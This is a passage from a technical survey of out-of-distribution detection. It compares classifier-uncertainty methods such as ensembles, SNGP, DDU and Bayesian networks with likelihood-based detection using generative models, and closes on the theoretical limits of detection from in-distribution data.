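Another objection is that a classifier can also be uncertain about ID inputs whose labels are hard to decide. Li and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about which known class is correct from uncertainty about whether an input is OOD, in work also published at ICML as *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*. A photograph of a cat beside a dog leaves a cat-dog classifier unsure of the label, although such photographs may be common in the training data.

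They tested this with ImageNet photographs that human annotators had previously found to contain objects from several of its classes. The OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. Five image classifiers were much more uncertain about the photographs with several labels than about other ID images. When these photographs served as the ID set, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Using difficult ID images makes this figure lower than the AUROC for ImageNet as a whole, but it shows that the scores barely distinguished ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones.

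The opposite error is confidence on OOD inputs. Li and colleagues measured it for 14 classifiers, with ImageNet as the ID data and three OOD datasets. With the largest class probability as the score, the average FPR95 was 66.5%. The average was also above 60% for entropy and for two scores based on the raw outputs. Larger models trained on more data did better but still made many errors. On ImageNet-OOD, FPR95 was 83% for ResNet-18, a small standard network, and 56% for the largest model, which was trained on a vast collection of internet images.

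A smaller experiment shows the second error more clearly. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish cars from trucks and then tested it on dogs. It labelled many dogs as trucks, with almost the same confidence as it had on real trucks. Training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from vehicles.

Their evidence from language is harder to interpret. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another wrongly accepted at least 95% of the examples in a second dataset, made from image captions. But the two datasets have the same task and the same three possible answers, so the shift is closer to covariate shift than to a new class. If the model answers the new examples correctly, its confidence is appropriate.

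All of these scores come from single networks and include aleatoric uncertainty. The ambiguity result is therefore an argument against using entropy or the largest probability, not directly against mutual information. The confident errors are a bigger problem for mutual information. If every version of the network has learned the same features, they may all classify the dog as a truck, leaving no disagreement for mutual information to measure.

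### Does more training data make detection worse?

Li and colleagues separately argue that epistemic uncertainty and the chance that an input is OOD must be different quantities. As ID data accumulates, the posterior over a network's weights concentrates around one solution. With unlimited data, no epistemic uncertainty remains, but aeroplanes and other OOD inputs still exist.

To illustrate this, they took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. They represented the posterior for that layer with a Laplace approximation, a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting weights. As the training set grew, the distribution narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network with fixed weights.

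How far this generalises depends on the model. The regression through the origin also becomes more certain everywhere as data are added. Increasing the number of training points at −2 or 2 from two to 1,000 reduces the variance at x = 10 from 11.1 to 0.025, but this is still 25 times the variance at x = 2. The order of the scores is unchanged, so the AUROC is too. Li and colleagues plotted the largest class probability of the averaged prediction, which epistemic uncertainty influences less, relative to aleatoric uncertainty, as it shrinks. The damage they found could therefore be smaller for a score that isolates disagreement between the networks.

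Some models stay uncertain outside the training region, as Pauwels, Bach and Vert showed for certain Gaussian processes. But when a last layer has a limited number of weights, ID data can determine all of them, and therefore the predictions for OOD inputs too. The argument is strongest for such models when data is plentiful.

### Networks designed to preserve distance

One response to these problems is to change the network so that its uncertainty depends on distance from the training data. Liu and colleagues, who argued for this distance awareness, trace part of the problem to the last layer. In an ordinary classifier, this layer multiplies the features by a set of weights for each class. The classifier's confidence grows as the features move away from the decision boundary, even when they are far from every training example.

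Their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process that has an RBF kernel. The approximation passes the features through 1,024 fixed, random cosine functions and fits a Bayesian linear model to their outputs. Because a cosine stays between −1 and 1, the class scores can't grow without limit, so the mechanism in Ulmer and Cinà's theorem does not apply. Cosines also appear in the wide networks that D'Angelo and Henning found suitable for detection.

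A last layer that measures distance is of little use if earlier layers have mapped unfamiliar inputs onto familiar features. SNGP therefore also constrains the hidden layers. It is designed for residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input, and it uses spectral normalisation to limit how much a weight matrix can stretch a vector. If the correction stretches distances by a factor of at most α < 1, the whole block multiplies any distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α, so two different inputs can't end up with identical features.

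The mathematical guarantee is weak for deep networks, though. With ten blocks and α = 0.5, distances could still shrink about a thousandfold or grow by a factor of 58. The bound also depends on how one measures distance between inputs, and for images the simplest choice is the distance between their pixel values. Liu and colleagues argue that the constraint usually preserves meaningful differences, but the proof doesn't establish this.

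In their experiments, SNGP detected OOD inputs better than an ensemble of ten ordinary networks. They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which, like the AUROC, is 1 for a perfect detector but depends on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested with house numbers as the OOD data, SNGP scored 0.990, the ensemble 0.964 and a single ordinary network 0.781. With CIFAR-100, whose objects are more similar to those of CIFAR-10, the scores were 0.905, 0.888 and 0.835. SNGP took 6 milliseconds per image and the ensemble 38. Both changes contributed. Using only the new last layer gave 0.976 on house numbers and 0.887 on CIFAR-100, and using only spectral normalisation gave 0.974 and 0.859.

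SNGP also improved out-of-distribution detection on text. Liu and colleagues used it to train a language model to recognise requests for 150 services, then tested the model on requests that fit none of them. The AUROC for detecting these requests was 0.969, compared with 0.897 for the same model without SNGP.

These results counter the objection that a network's uncertainty does not depend on distance, at least for the datasets tested. Contraction is still a problem in principle, because a last layer with only 1,024 cosine functions has a limited number of weights, and enough ID data could determine them all.

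### Measuring density in the features

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether the special last layer was necessary. Their method, DDU, keeps the residual connections and spectral normalisation but trains an ordinary softmax classifier. After training, it fits one normal distribution to the features of each class. DDU assigns high epistemic uncertainty to inputs whose features have low density under the resulting mixture, and uses the entropy of the softmax to measure aleatoric uncertainty. Fitting requires no OOD data, and estimating uncertainty takes only one pass through one network.

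They compared it with SNGP and with an ensemble of five networks, all trained on CIFAR-10. The figures are AUROCs averaged over 25 runs.

| Method and score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| SNGP, entropy | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU, feature density | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble, entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
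| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

DDU roughly matched the ensemble with much less computation. But SNGP did not show the advantage over ensembles that Liu and colleagues had reported, and on house numbers it was no better than a single ordinary network. One difference is that Liu and colleagues used an uncertainty score based on the raw outputs, because it worked better for distance-aware models, while Mukhoti and colleagues used entropy. The benefit of SNGP therefore seems to depend on the score used.

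The table also shows that ordinary ensembles are often more uncertain on OOD images, despite the theoretical objections. Isolating the epistemic part made little difference, with mutual information doing slightly better than entropy on one dataset and slightly worse on the other two. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest this is because standard benchmarks contain few of the ambiguous images that would expose entropy's weakness.

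To expose it, they built Dirty-MNIST, which adds ambiguous digits, with more than one plausible reading, to the usual handwritten ones. They used pictures of clothing as OOD data. Softmax entropy was high for the ambiguous digits but could take almost any value for clothing, so it did not separate ID from OOD inputs. Feature density did separate them, because it was high for both clear and ambiguous digits and low for clothing. As the training set grew, the density of the digits rose while their entropy stayed about the same, as expected if low density indicates epistemic uncertainty and high entropy indicates aleatoric uncertainty. This directly answers Li and colleagues' objection about ambiguous labels, although on a much simpler dataset than ImageNet.

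The separation depended on the network. In two older architectures without residual connections or spectral normalisation, the densities of digits and clothing overlapped, a failure known as feature collapse. Because the architectures differed in several ways, this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from spectral normalisation.

DDU also avoids the objection about contraction, since more data makes its density estimate more precise without driving the uncertainty of OOD inputs to zero. But it measures uncertainty by feature density instead of disagreement between plausible networks. Mukhoti and colleagues justify this by arguing that adding an input to the training set should lower the epistemic uncertainty at that input, and doing so raises the feature density there. By this measure, an input can be uncertain even when its label is easy to predict, as in the periodic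 example. DDU is therefore good evidence that a network's features can reveal unfamiliar inputs, but weaker evidence that uncertainty about its weights can do so.

Confident errors remain possible if the features of unfamiliar inputs resemble those of familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the OOD data. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely, and a detector based on distance from each class had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. They did not report using spectral normalisation, so this is not a direct test of DDU. Still, preventing different inputs from having identical features does not ensure that the features of dogs will lie outside the region occupied by those of cats. Li and colleagues also doubt that density is the right quantity or that ID data alone can identify the relevant features.

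### When training data is scarce

If the posterior contracts as data accumulates, Bayesian methods should have the most to offer when data is limited. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested this with small samples of handwritten digits. They compared a Bayesian neural network with an ordinary one of the same basic design, and used clothing and three collections of letters or other characters as OOD data. Averaging their AUROCs over the four OOD datasets gives these figures:

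| Training images | Ordinary network, entropy | Bayesian network, entropy | Bayesian network, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.468 | 0.858 | 0.867 |
| 1,000 | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| 5,000 | 0.794 | 0.956 | 0.953 |

The Bayesian network's advantage in detection was largest with 500 images, where the ordinary network did slightly worse than chance. Part of the gap may reflect better learning in general, since the Bayesian network also classified 92.6% of digits correctly, against 84.2% for the ordinary one. With 5,000 images, the two had almost the same accuracy (97.9% and 97.0%), but the Bayesian network was still far better at detection.

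Detection with mutual information also improved on all four OOD datasets as the training set grew. This is the opposite of the trend that Li and colleagues found, and it suggests that at these sizes, learning better features or a better classifier matters more than the contraction of the posterior. More ID data therefore need not make detection worse at the training set sizes many practical projects use, though this doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' argument about unlimited data.

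The advantage was much smaller on photographs. Raina and Schmah used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and started both networks from weights learned on ImageNet. Entropy gave an average AUROC of 0.905 for the ordinary network and 0.912 for the Bayesian one, while mutual information reached only 0.687. Raina and Schmah attribute the weaker results to the prior, which was a single normal distribution for each weight, whereas the digit experiments used a more flexible mixture of two. This explanation fits D'Angelo and Henning's finding that the prior shapes uncertainty away from the data, but the photograph and digit experiments also differed in architecture, dataset and pretraining, so the prior may not be the only cause.

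## Can the likelihood of an input show that it is out of distribution?

A classifier's uncertainty is an indirect guide to whether an input has a low density p(x) under the training distribution, and estimating the density itself is more direct. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop proposed fitting a density model to the training inputs, ignoring their labels, and flagging any new input whose estimated density is below a threshold. Researchers call this estimate the likelihood of the input. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) explain in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that the threshold is commonly set so that the region with density above it holds a fixed share of the probability, such as 95%.

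### How generative models supply a density

A photograph consists of thousands of numbers, so estimating its density takes a flexible generative model, which learns to produce new examples resembling its training data. An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, goes through an image one value at a time and predicts each value from the ones before it. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to the actual values yields the likelihood of the whole image:

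p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

A normalising flow, such as Glow, uses an invertible function f to turn the image into a list of numbers of the same length. Training makes these numbers follow a simple distribution p_z, usually a standard Gaussian. The log-likelihood is then

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f. The last term, the volume term, corrects for stretching. If f doubles a single number, for example, it spreads nearby inputs over twice the width, so the density at x is twice the density at f(x).

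Other generative models only approximate the likelihood. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a code and reconstructs it, while a diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Their training losses provide a bound on the log-likelihood, or an estimate of such a bound.

Papers usually report likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) explains that −log₂ p(x) is also roughly the number of bits a compression program based on the model would need to store the image.

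### House numbers that look more probable than the training data

An experiment by DeepMind researchers undermined confidence in Bishop's method. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and then tested it on pictures from Street View House Numbers (SVHN). The model assigned a far higher probability to the house numbers, which averaged 2.389 bits per dimension against 3.464 for CIFAR-10 test images (fewer bits mean higher probability). Each image has 3,072 values, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits per image. A Glow model trained on clothing also assigned a higher probability to handwritten digits, at 1.833 bits per dimension, than to clothing, at 2.958.

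PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 also gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference. But a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave its highest likelihood to images of a single colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

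These models are old, but the result started a dispute about its cause, which still matters for newer models. House numbers might really have a high density under the CIFAR-10 distribution, or the models might have estimated that density badly.

### Dense regions that hold almost no probability

In many dimensions, a region can have a very high density and still contain almost none of the probability. Take a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions. Its log-density at x is

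−(3,072/2) ln(2π) − ‖x‖²/2.

Each squared coordinate averages 1, so a typical sample has ‖x‖² close to 3,072 and lies about 55 units from the origin. At the origin ‖x‖² is 0, so the log-density there is about 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample. Yet samples almost never fall near the origin, because the region around it has so little volume. Halving the distance from 55 units multiplies the density by about 2¹⁶⁶², but a ball of half the radius has only 1/2³⁰⁷² of the volume.

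Almost all samples therefore lie in a thin shell. This shell is an example of a typical set, the set of inputs whose log-density is close to the distribution's average. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggested that images of house numbers lie in a high-density region outside the CIFAR-10 model's typical set, much like the origin of the Gaussian. As evidence, it noted that the model never generates anything resembling a house number, even though it assigns such images high likelihood.

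Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, find this implausible as an account of the true CIFAR-10 distribution, because it implies that a sample from CIFAR-10 could, very rarely, be a house number. They argue that nobody would expect a house number even in an infinite sample, so the true density of house numbers under CIFAR-10 should be zero and the high likelihood must be an error in the model. Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical that the two distributions are completely separate, since adding even slight Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 makes its density positive everywhere. However, slight noise alone would give house numbers only a minute density, which does not explain why the model assigns them higher likelihoods than the training images.

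### Simple images and low-level statistics

Another explanation, from Nalisnick and colleagues, is that the pixel values of house numbers have roughly the same average as those of CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They used these variances in an approximate calculation for a version of Glow with the same volume term for every input, and it predicted a higher likelihood for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images whatever the model's weights were. Making images greyer, which reduces the variance, also raised their likelihood.

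Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh tested how much of the likelihood comes from small-scale detail. They trained one autoregressive model that could use all earlier pixels and another that could use only earlier pixels within three rows or columns. The figures are in bits per dimension.

| Test images | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ID) | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| House numbers (OOD) | 2.13 | 2.13 |
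| Celebrity faces (OOD) | 3.33 | 3.35 |

Giving the model more of the image helped with CIFAR-10 but not at all with images of house numbers. The high likelihood of the house-number images seems to come from smooth patches, where a pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours. Pixels in such patches relate to their neighbours in much the same way in most photographs.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, express the effect of simplicity as a formula. If inputs come from a distribution Q, the average log-likelihood that a model gives them is

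−KL(Q ‖ model) − H(Q).

The first term measures how badly the model fits Q, and the second is the entropy of Q, which is lower for simpler and more predictable data. Suppose a model fits the training distribution perfectly, and that distribution has an entropy of 10 bits. ID inputs will then have an average log-likelihood of −10 bits. If Q has a divergence of 5 bits and an entropy of 3 bits, its inputs will average −8 bits, so the model will give them a higher likelihood on average than ID inputs.

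This requires the model to give some probability to every input that Q can produce, because otherwise the divergence is infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore accept that poor fit may be part of the cause. They did not measure the two terms separately for real images.

### Errors that test data cannot reveal

In the same formula, a model's score on ID test data combines its error with the entropy of the true distribution. Because that entropy is unknown, nobody can check whether the error is close to zero, as *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) points out.

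Even a tiny error in a model could make out-of-distribution images more probable than ordinary ones. A Glow model trained on house numbers gave them 2.057 bits per dimension. If a perfect model of CIFAR-10 were altered so that one millionth of its probability went to this model of house numbers, its log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 would fall by about a millionth of a nat per image, which no test would detect, and it would almost never generate a house number. But a house number would take only 20 more bits to encode than under the Glow model, or 0.006 bits per dimension. At about 2.06 bits per dimension, the altered model would still give it a much higher likelihood than an ordinary CIFAR-10 image.

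The explanations are therefore compatible. House numbers can lie outside the model's typical set because of an error, and because they are simple, a small amount of misplaced probability can give them a very high density. We can't tell from the absence of house numbers among a model's samples whether the model or the true distribution is responsible for that density.

The failure also occurs without a deep network. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, fitted a single multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 pixels and used low likelihood to detect images of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.02, worse than the 0.16 of a deep autoregressive model. They took this as a reason not to attribute the failure to deep generative models in particular, although a single Gaussian fits photographs poorly.

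### Density depends on how the input is written

A separate problem would remain even with a perfect model, because density is probability per unit of volume, and the size of a volume depends on the coordinates. Suppose the brightness x of a set of photographs lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so bright photographs are more common. An engineer could record x² or x³ instead without losing any information. The new density would be the old one divided by the derivative of the transformation.

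| Recorded value | Density of a dark photograph (x = 0.2) | Density of a bright photograph (x = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x³ | 3.33 | 0.83 |

With x, the dark photograph looks more unusual, and with x², the two look equally unusual. With x³, the other photograph looks more unusual, even though the photographs and their probabilities are the same in all three cases.

Le Lan and Dinh proved that an invertible change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. In two or more dimensions, such a change can also swap the densities of a chosen ID input and a chosen OOD input without altering the overall distribution. They note that camera settings and image processing already transform the data before a density model receives it, usually for reasons unrelated to detection.

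Their proofs assume that the density is positive everywhere. An input with zero density still has zero density after any smooth invertible change of coordinates, so a perfect model could still detect it. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath consider this the realistic case. The argument also applies less directly to digital images, whose pixels take a limited number of values. Relabelling those values leaves each image's probability unchanged, but the result still depends on choices such as the resolution and the number of brightness levels.

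### Typicality tests

If OOD inputs can be too probable as well as too improbable, a detector can flag both. Nalisnick and colleagues' 2019 test averages −log p(x) over a batch of inputs and measures how far this average is from the training set's. Resampling batches from a validation set shows how large a difference to expect from ID data, which gives the threshold. Larger batches make the average more precise, but every input in a batch must come from the same source, and a classifier usually needs a separate decision about each input.

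The test assumes that OOD inputs differ from ID inputs in average likelihood. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, the point whose coordinates are all 1 has a squared distance from the origin of 3,072, so its log-density is typical. But the mean of its coordinates is 1, while a real sample's mean would be within a few hundredths of 0. Li and colleagues use a similar comparison to argue that typicality depends on which property one measures. Even the origin looks typical if one measures the mean of the coordinates. Typicality tests based on density also depend on the coordinate system, as density does.

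Wang and colleagues measured a different property, the correlation between an autoregressive model's prediction errors. These errors should be uncorrelated on ID images, so the "white noise" test flags images whose errors are correlated. The test assumes that OOD images contain structure that the model cannot predict, and that this structure makes the errors correlated.

### Ratios against a background model

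Another repair compares two densities:

background density of x / ID density of x.

A high ratio suggests that the input is OOD. Changing the coordinates doesn't affect the ratio, because it multiplies both densities by the same factor. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that the entropy of the incoming data also cancels on average, so the ratio, unlike the likelihood, doesn't automatically favor simple images.

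The ratio would be the best possible score if the background were the true OOD distribution. The difficulty is choosing the background, which amounts to a guess about OOD inputs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem describe three choices from earlier work: a model trained on randomly perturbed ID images, a model trained on millions of general images, and an ordinary image compressor such as PNG. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh use their local model as the background, assuming that small-scale detail is common to all images and that OOD images differ in larger structures. According to Le Lan and Dinh, Bishop interpreted his threshold as a ratio too, with a uniform background that treats OOD inputs as equally likely to be anywhere in the chosen coordinates.

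Wang and colleagues compared these approaches using deep autoregressive models, with a compressor as the background for the ratio. The table gives AUROCs.

| Score | CIFAR-10 vs faces | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | Tiny ImageNet vs CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet vs house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Unusual likelihood, high or low | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
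| Ratio to compressor | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| White noise test | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

In each heading, the ID dataset comes first. Every repair does better than plain likelihood on house numbers, but none is best on every pair of datasets, and the compressor ratio does worse than chance when CIFAR-10 is the OOD data. Flagging unusually high likelihoods lowers the AUROC on faces from 0.88 to 0.77. Each result depends on whether the OOD images differ from the ID images in the way the score relies on.

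### Better models of the data, worse detectors

Li and colleagues (2025) argue that likelihood is the wrong thing to measure, because an input's probability under the training distribution does not show whether it came from a different distribution. In their example, ID inputs come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the ID data gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because it also flags ID inputs far below 0, where OOD inputs are even rarer. A terrible model with its mean at −10 gives 0.92, because it correctly ranks larger values as more likely to be OOD. Choosing this model would require knowing about the OOD data.

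They found a similar conflict with real images. In one experiment, they fitted a Gaussian mixture to the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with one Gaussian per class and a covariance matrix estimated from the data. They then moved this matrix step by step towards the identity matrix, which ignores correlations between features and differences in their spread. The model fitted ID data steadily worse, but it detected ImageNet-OOD images better at every step.

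Among RealNVP flows of several sizes trained on celebrity faces, those that fit the faces worst were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 images. Beyond a certain point, however, flows with better likelihoods on faces had a lower AUROC. Improving the fit can therefore help at first, but it is not a reliable way to choose a detector.

Their test of a Diffusion Transformer, a more modern image generator trained on ImageNet, shows that a strong generator can still fail at detection, though the test did not vary the quality of fit. Using the diffusion loss as the score, the model detected photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist reasonably well but failed badly on pictures of textures. It could often remove noise from the textures accurately, even though it had never trained on that collection. The diffusion loss only approximates the likelihood, so the failure may not apply to every score derived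 from the model.

Part of the problem is that a density model represents distinctions that don't matter for detection. In another example from Li and colleagues, the training data covers 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that learns the breed frequencies will give an ordinary dog a much lower likelihood than an ordinary cat, although neither is OOD. Li and colleagues suggest modelling a coarser description of the input that keeps only the relevant differences.

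### Density in learned features

The features of a trained network are one such description. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, fitted a generative model to a classifier's features and found that the classifier tended to make mistakes on inputs whose features had low probability. They used this to detect OOD inputs, misclassified test images and images altered to fool the classifier. Mukhoti and colleagues' DDU relies on the same idea and separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers well.

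Some researchers still support using likelihood to detect out-of-distribution inputs. *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, cites 2025 work on diffusion models that evaluates likelihood in a learned feature space, and argues that this brings density estimates closer to the meaning of an image.

Le Lan and Dinh show that likelihood still depends on the choice of coordinates when it is computed on features, even if the features contain only relevant information. Using features adds an assumption about which differences matter. This assumption works well for DDU on house numbers. In Li and colleagues' mixture experiment, the features were useful, but the covariance that best described the ID data weighted them wrongly for detection.

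### Domain uncertainty as a third kind

Aldomà and colleagues propose to treat doubt about the input itself as "domain uncertainty", separate from aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They represent it by p(x | D), the density of the input given the training data D, where a low density means high domain uncertainty. Multiplying this by the usual prediction gives the joint distribution of input and label:

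p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) · p(y | x, D).

They add a third kind of uncertainty because aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, as usually measured, both concern the label. The mutual information for an ensemble of five networks can't exceed ln 5, or 1.61 nats, however strange the input is. For detection, this limit matters less than the mistakes that all the networks share, since most ID inputs have mutual information far below it.

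In one experiment, an ensemble of five CIFAR-10 networks classified a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers. The images with the highest uncertainty were removed, and accuracy was measured on the rest. Removing images by epistemic uncertainty worked less well than removing them by aleatoric uncertainty or the largest class probability. House numbers did not have systematically higher epistemic uncertainty than CIFAR-10 images. By contrast, Mukhoti and colleagues found that an ensemble's mutual information separated the same two datasets well, so the outcome must depend on the networks or how they were trained.

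Weighting the predictions by the true input density improved the results substantially. But a deployed system would not have the true density, so the experiment shows that it helps to know which inputs belong to the domain, not that a density model can supply this knowledge. Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge that p(x | D) is very difficult to estimate for complex data, and that one cannot tell from the joint distribution which kind of uncertainty caused a low value.

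The distinction is still useful because one kind of uncertainty can be high when the other is low. For example, D'Angelo and Henning's periodic Gaussian process has low epistemic uncertainty even on inputs far outside its domain.

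## Why is in-distribution data not enough to build or test a detector?

Engineers can use OOD data to train, tune and evaluate a detector. In training, the network learns from both ID and OOD examples. In tuning, engineers use OOD examples to choose between scores or settings, such as which of the network's features to use. In evaluation, they measure how many OOD inputs the finished detector catches.

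An engineer can train and tune a detector without OOD data, but always needs OOD data to evaluate it. DDU, for example, fits its densities to ID features alone, and an engineer can choose a detector's settings in advance. Ancell and colleagues trained their network only on ordinary images, but had to make OOD images to test it.

### What in-distribution data can measure

A detector can err by flagging ID inputs (false alarms) or accepting OOD inputs (misses). ID data is enough to control the false-alarm rate. If an engineer scores 10,000 held-out ID inputs and sets the threshold to flag 5% of them, the false-alarm rate on new ID inputs will also be 5%, give or take a few tenths of a percentage point. This works for any score, even one that separates ID from OOD inputs poorly.

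ID data alone can't be used to measure a detector's miss rate, the fraction of OOD inputs it fails to flag. A detector that ignores its input and flags 5% of cases at random has a false-alarm rate of 5% but misses 95% of OOD inputs. Even a sensible detector's miss rate can be almost anything, depending on the OOD inputs. Suppose the ID inputs are single numbers from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A detector that flags every number more than 1.96 away from zero has a false-alarm rate of 5%. With the same ID data, it misses 2% of OOD inputs from N(4, 1), 48% of those from N(2, 1), and practically all of those from N(0, 0.1²), which cluster around zero.

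These miss rates are the detector's FPR95 on the three OOD distributions. Computing FPR95 therefore requires OOD data, and so does computing the AUROC, which compares OOD inputs with ID ones.

### The best score depends on the OOD distribution

A result from 1933, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the best possible detector when both distributions are known. Among all detectors with a given false-alarm rate, the one that catches the most OOD inputs flags those with the highest likelihood ratio,

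q(x) / p(x),

where q is the density of the OOD distribution and p that of the ID distribution. Because this holds at every false-alarm rate, the likelihood ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, accordingly describe the benchmark task as ordinary binary classification, with samples from both distributions available.

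To illustrate the lemma, suppose 5% of ordinary pet photographs are dark, a different 5% are blurry, and the engineer will tolerate a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detector can flag all the dark photographs or all the blurry ones, but not both. If 60% of OOD photographs are dark and 10% are blurry, the likelihood ratios are 12 and 2, and flagging the dark ones catches six times as many OOD inputs. If the OOD percentages were swapped, flagging the blurry ones would be better. The ID density can't determine which group to flag, because dark and blurry photographs are equally common among ID inputs.

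The same problem arises with the normal distributions. The table gives the AUROC of four scores when the ID data comes from N(0, 1).

| Score | OOD from N(2, 1) | OOD from N(−2, 1) | OOD from N(0, 0.1²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| −x | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| \|x\| | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| −\|x\| | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.94 |

If the ID data follow N(0, 1) and the OOD data follow N(2, 1), the likelihood ratio is exp(2x − 2), which increases with x, so x is the best score. For OOD data from N(−2, 1) the best score is −x, and for N(0, 0.1²) it is −|x|. A perfect density model of the ID data ranks inputs by |x|, because the density falls with distance from zero. This score is best only for certain OOD distributions, such as an equal mixture of N(2, 1) and N(−2, 1), so using it is a guess that OOD inputs lie on both sides of the ID data.

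Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath showed that even knowing the ID density exactly may not give the best detector. They treated a trained Glow model as the true source of the ID images, so they could compute the density exactly. They then briefly trained a second Glow model on 40,000 images generated by the first. The second model fitted the ID images worse (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but detected photographs of celebrity faces better (AUROC 0.98 against 0.96).

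This can happen only if the two distributions overlap, because otherwise the true density would separate them perfectly. Even without overlap, a finite training set is not enough to determine exactly where the ID density reaches zero.

### No detector beats chance on everything

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also proved that for practically any score, there is an OOD distribution on which it does no better than chance. A score reduces each input to a single number, so many different inputs share each value. One can therefore construct an OOD distribution that has different inputs from the ID distribution but produces each score equally often.

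If ID data are drawn from N(0, 1) and OOD data are the absolute values of such draws, the score |x| has the same distribution in both groups, so its AUROC is 0.5. Flagging positive inputs as OOD would give an AUROC of 0.75, because all OOD inputs are positive but only half of ID inputs are.

The theorem assumes that the score gives the same value to different inputs for more than a negligible share of ID data. A score that reduces a photograph's thousands of pixel values to one number almost certainly meets this condition. The theorem also assumes that the detector evaluates one input at a time. It applies even to a score based on perfect knowledge of the ID distribution, so more training data does not solve the problem.

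However, an OOD distribution constructed to defeat a particular score may be unlike anything a deployed system would meet, so the theorem does not rule out a detector that works on all the OOD inputs that matter in practice. It does mean that any claim that a detector works depends on an assumption about which OOD inputs will arrive. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath conclude that researchers should state that assumption.

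### When more in-distribution data is enough

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 conference paper on when an algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs from ID data alone. Each detection problem pairs an ID distribution with an OOD distribution, and the paper considers families of these problems. Given a class of detectors, such as all those that a network of a certain size can represent, a family is learnable if some algorithm approaches the performance of the best detector in the class on every problem in the family as its ID training set grows. The algorithm must also improve at a guaranteed rate that holds for the whole family.

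The family of all possible out-of-distribution detection problems is not learnable, whether we measure performance by average error or by AUROC. This holds as long as the class of detectors includes some that behave differently, such as two scores that rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders.

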